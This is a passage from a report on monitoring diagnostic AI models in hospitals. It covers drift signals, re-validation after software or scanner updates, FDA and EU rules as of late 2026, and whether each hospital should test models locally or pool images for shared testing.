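| Share of images rejected | Poor photographs, older patients | Errors on the accepted images |
| Share of alarms that prove right | More false alarms, or a rarer disease | Ill people whom the model cleared |
| Disagreement with doctors | A worse model, or doctors who defer to it more | Mistakes that both make |

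The share of patients flagged is the easiest measure to track. In the screening example with 1% of people ill and 90% sensitivity and specificity, the model flags 10.8% of patients. If a clinic screens 1,000 people a week and nothing has changed, the weekly figure will almost always fall between about 8% and 14%. A change that tripled the share, like the Scottish mammography upgrade, would stand out in the first week. But the fall in sensitivity to 75% in the screening example would barely change the share, and the clinic would need data from more than 300,000 patients to detect it reliably.

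If doctors disagree with the model less often over time, the model may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking its output. To find out which, the hospital can have a doctor read a small random sample of images without seeing that output.

Watching every signal in every group would produce frequent false alarms. If a hospital tracked five signals in each of 20 groups, and each of those 100 measurements crossed its limit by chance one week in 370, it would get a false alarm about once a month. It is better to choose a few signals and groups and decide in advance what will happen when one crosses its limit. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* proposes such a rule for fairness, which is to reassess the model when the gap between groups grows by a set amount.

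Official incident databases can't replace local monitoring. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for the 691 devices, 458 of them malfunctions. Staff notice when a machine stops working, but when a model clears an ill patient, they may never learn of the mistake and so can't report it.

### When the software or the scanner changes

A validation applies only to the model version and equipment tested, as the updates to tuberculosis products and Scottish mammography machines showed.

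Before installing a new version of the model, a hospital can run it and the old version on a fixed set of local images with known diagnoses. It should compare the results by patient group, because an update can help on average and still harm some patients. Suppose the new version catches 184 of 200 ill patients, up from 180, but only 38 of the 50 who are over 80, down from 44. The drop among older patients would be a reason to delay the update, even though the overall figure would justify it.

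This check doesn't work for a new scanner, since all the stored images came from the old one. The hospital should return to a silent run on the new scanner until it has enough images from it. The purchase contract should require the manufacturer to announce every update in advance, and before changing a scanner's settings, the radiology department should tell whoever monitors the model.

American manufacturers can now get some updates approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives final guidance on plans that list the changes a company intends to make and how it will test them. Only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024 had one. A company doesn't have to submit a new application for each change its plan covers, but having a plan doesn't mean the change has been tested on a particular hospital's patients.

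### The rules at the end of 2026

The FDA's main guidance on AI devices is still a draft, and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests at least three sites in different parts of the United States. It also recommends that developers set success criteria in advance and plan to analyse results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment. Unless developers make a specific claim about a group, they don't need to test enough patients to draw firm conclusions about it, so a device could follow the guidance and still have a large, undetected gap in performance between groups. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is among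 the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

Rules for medical chat models are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is law. Article 10 requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to be representative and to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use it. High-risk systems include most AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. A company that trained a model only on X-rays from Boston would have to explain why those data suit a hospital in Romania. Hospitals will also have duties, such as monitoring the systems they use.

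These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through medical device law, so the duties could change before they take effect. Existing medical device law still applies.

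The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, are voluntary but more specific about data. More than 350 people from 58 countries helped develop the 29 recommendations. People who create a dataset should describe who is in it, who is missing and how they recorded traits such as ethnicity. People who use it should identify the groups at risk of harm, test the model on each, and report any gaps in performance. A hospital could put these points in its contracts without waiting for a regulator.

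### Should every hospital test its own model?

Youssef and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nature Medicine* that repeated local validation should replace the usual test at a few outside hospitals. The evidence on population shift supports this. A model's fairness in Boston was often a poor predictor of its fairness elsewhere, and the same prostate model led to more unnecessary biopsies in Stockholm and fewer in London. A manufacturer can test at many outside hospitals, but none of them will have exactly the same patients, scanners and staff as the buyer.

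Small hospitals may be unable to afford a full comparison between groups, which needs hundreds of ill patients and someone who can analyse the results. A rural hospital might not see that many ill patients in ten years. Requiring the comparison everywhere could therefore leave the poorest districts without useful software. Money already seems to affect whether hospitals check their models. Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Health Affairs* that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have done so. Most of those models used patient records rather than images.

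Shared testing would reduce the cost. Walston and colleagues suggest partnerships between public bodies and companies, or a network of outside laboratories that test products for many hospitals. A laboratory in a big city, like any outside test, might use images that don't match a hospital's own patients and scanners, so hospitals with similar patients and scanners would do better to pool their images. Twenty district hospitals with ten tuberculosis patients each could together supply the 200 that none of them has alone.

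Each hospital could then run a much smaller check of its own. For example, it could test the model on archived images of 50 patients with confirmed disease and reject the model if it misses more than ten. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail about 1% of the time, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 60% would fail more than 99% of the time. A model with a sensitivity of 80% would still pass more often than not, so the check can catch a severe failure like the one in Toronto but can't reliably detect a moderate gap between groups. The pooled test is needed to find those gaps, and the manufacturer should pay for it because it profits from every sale.
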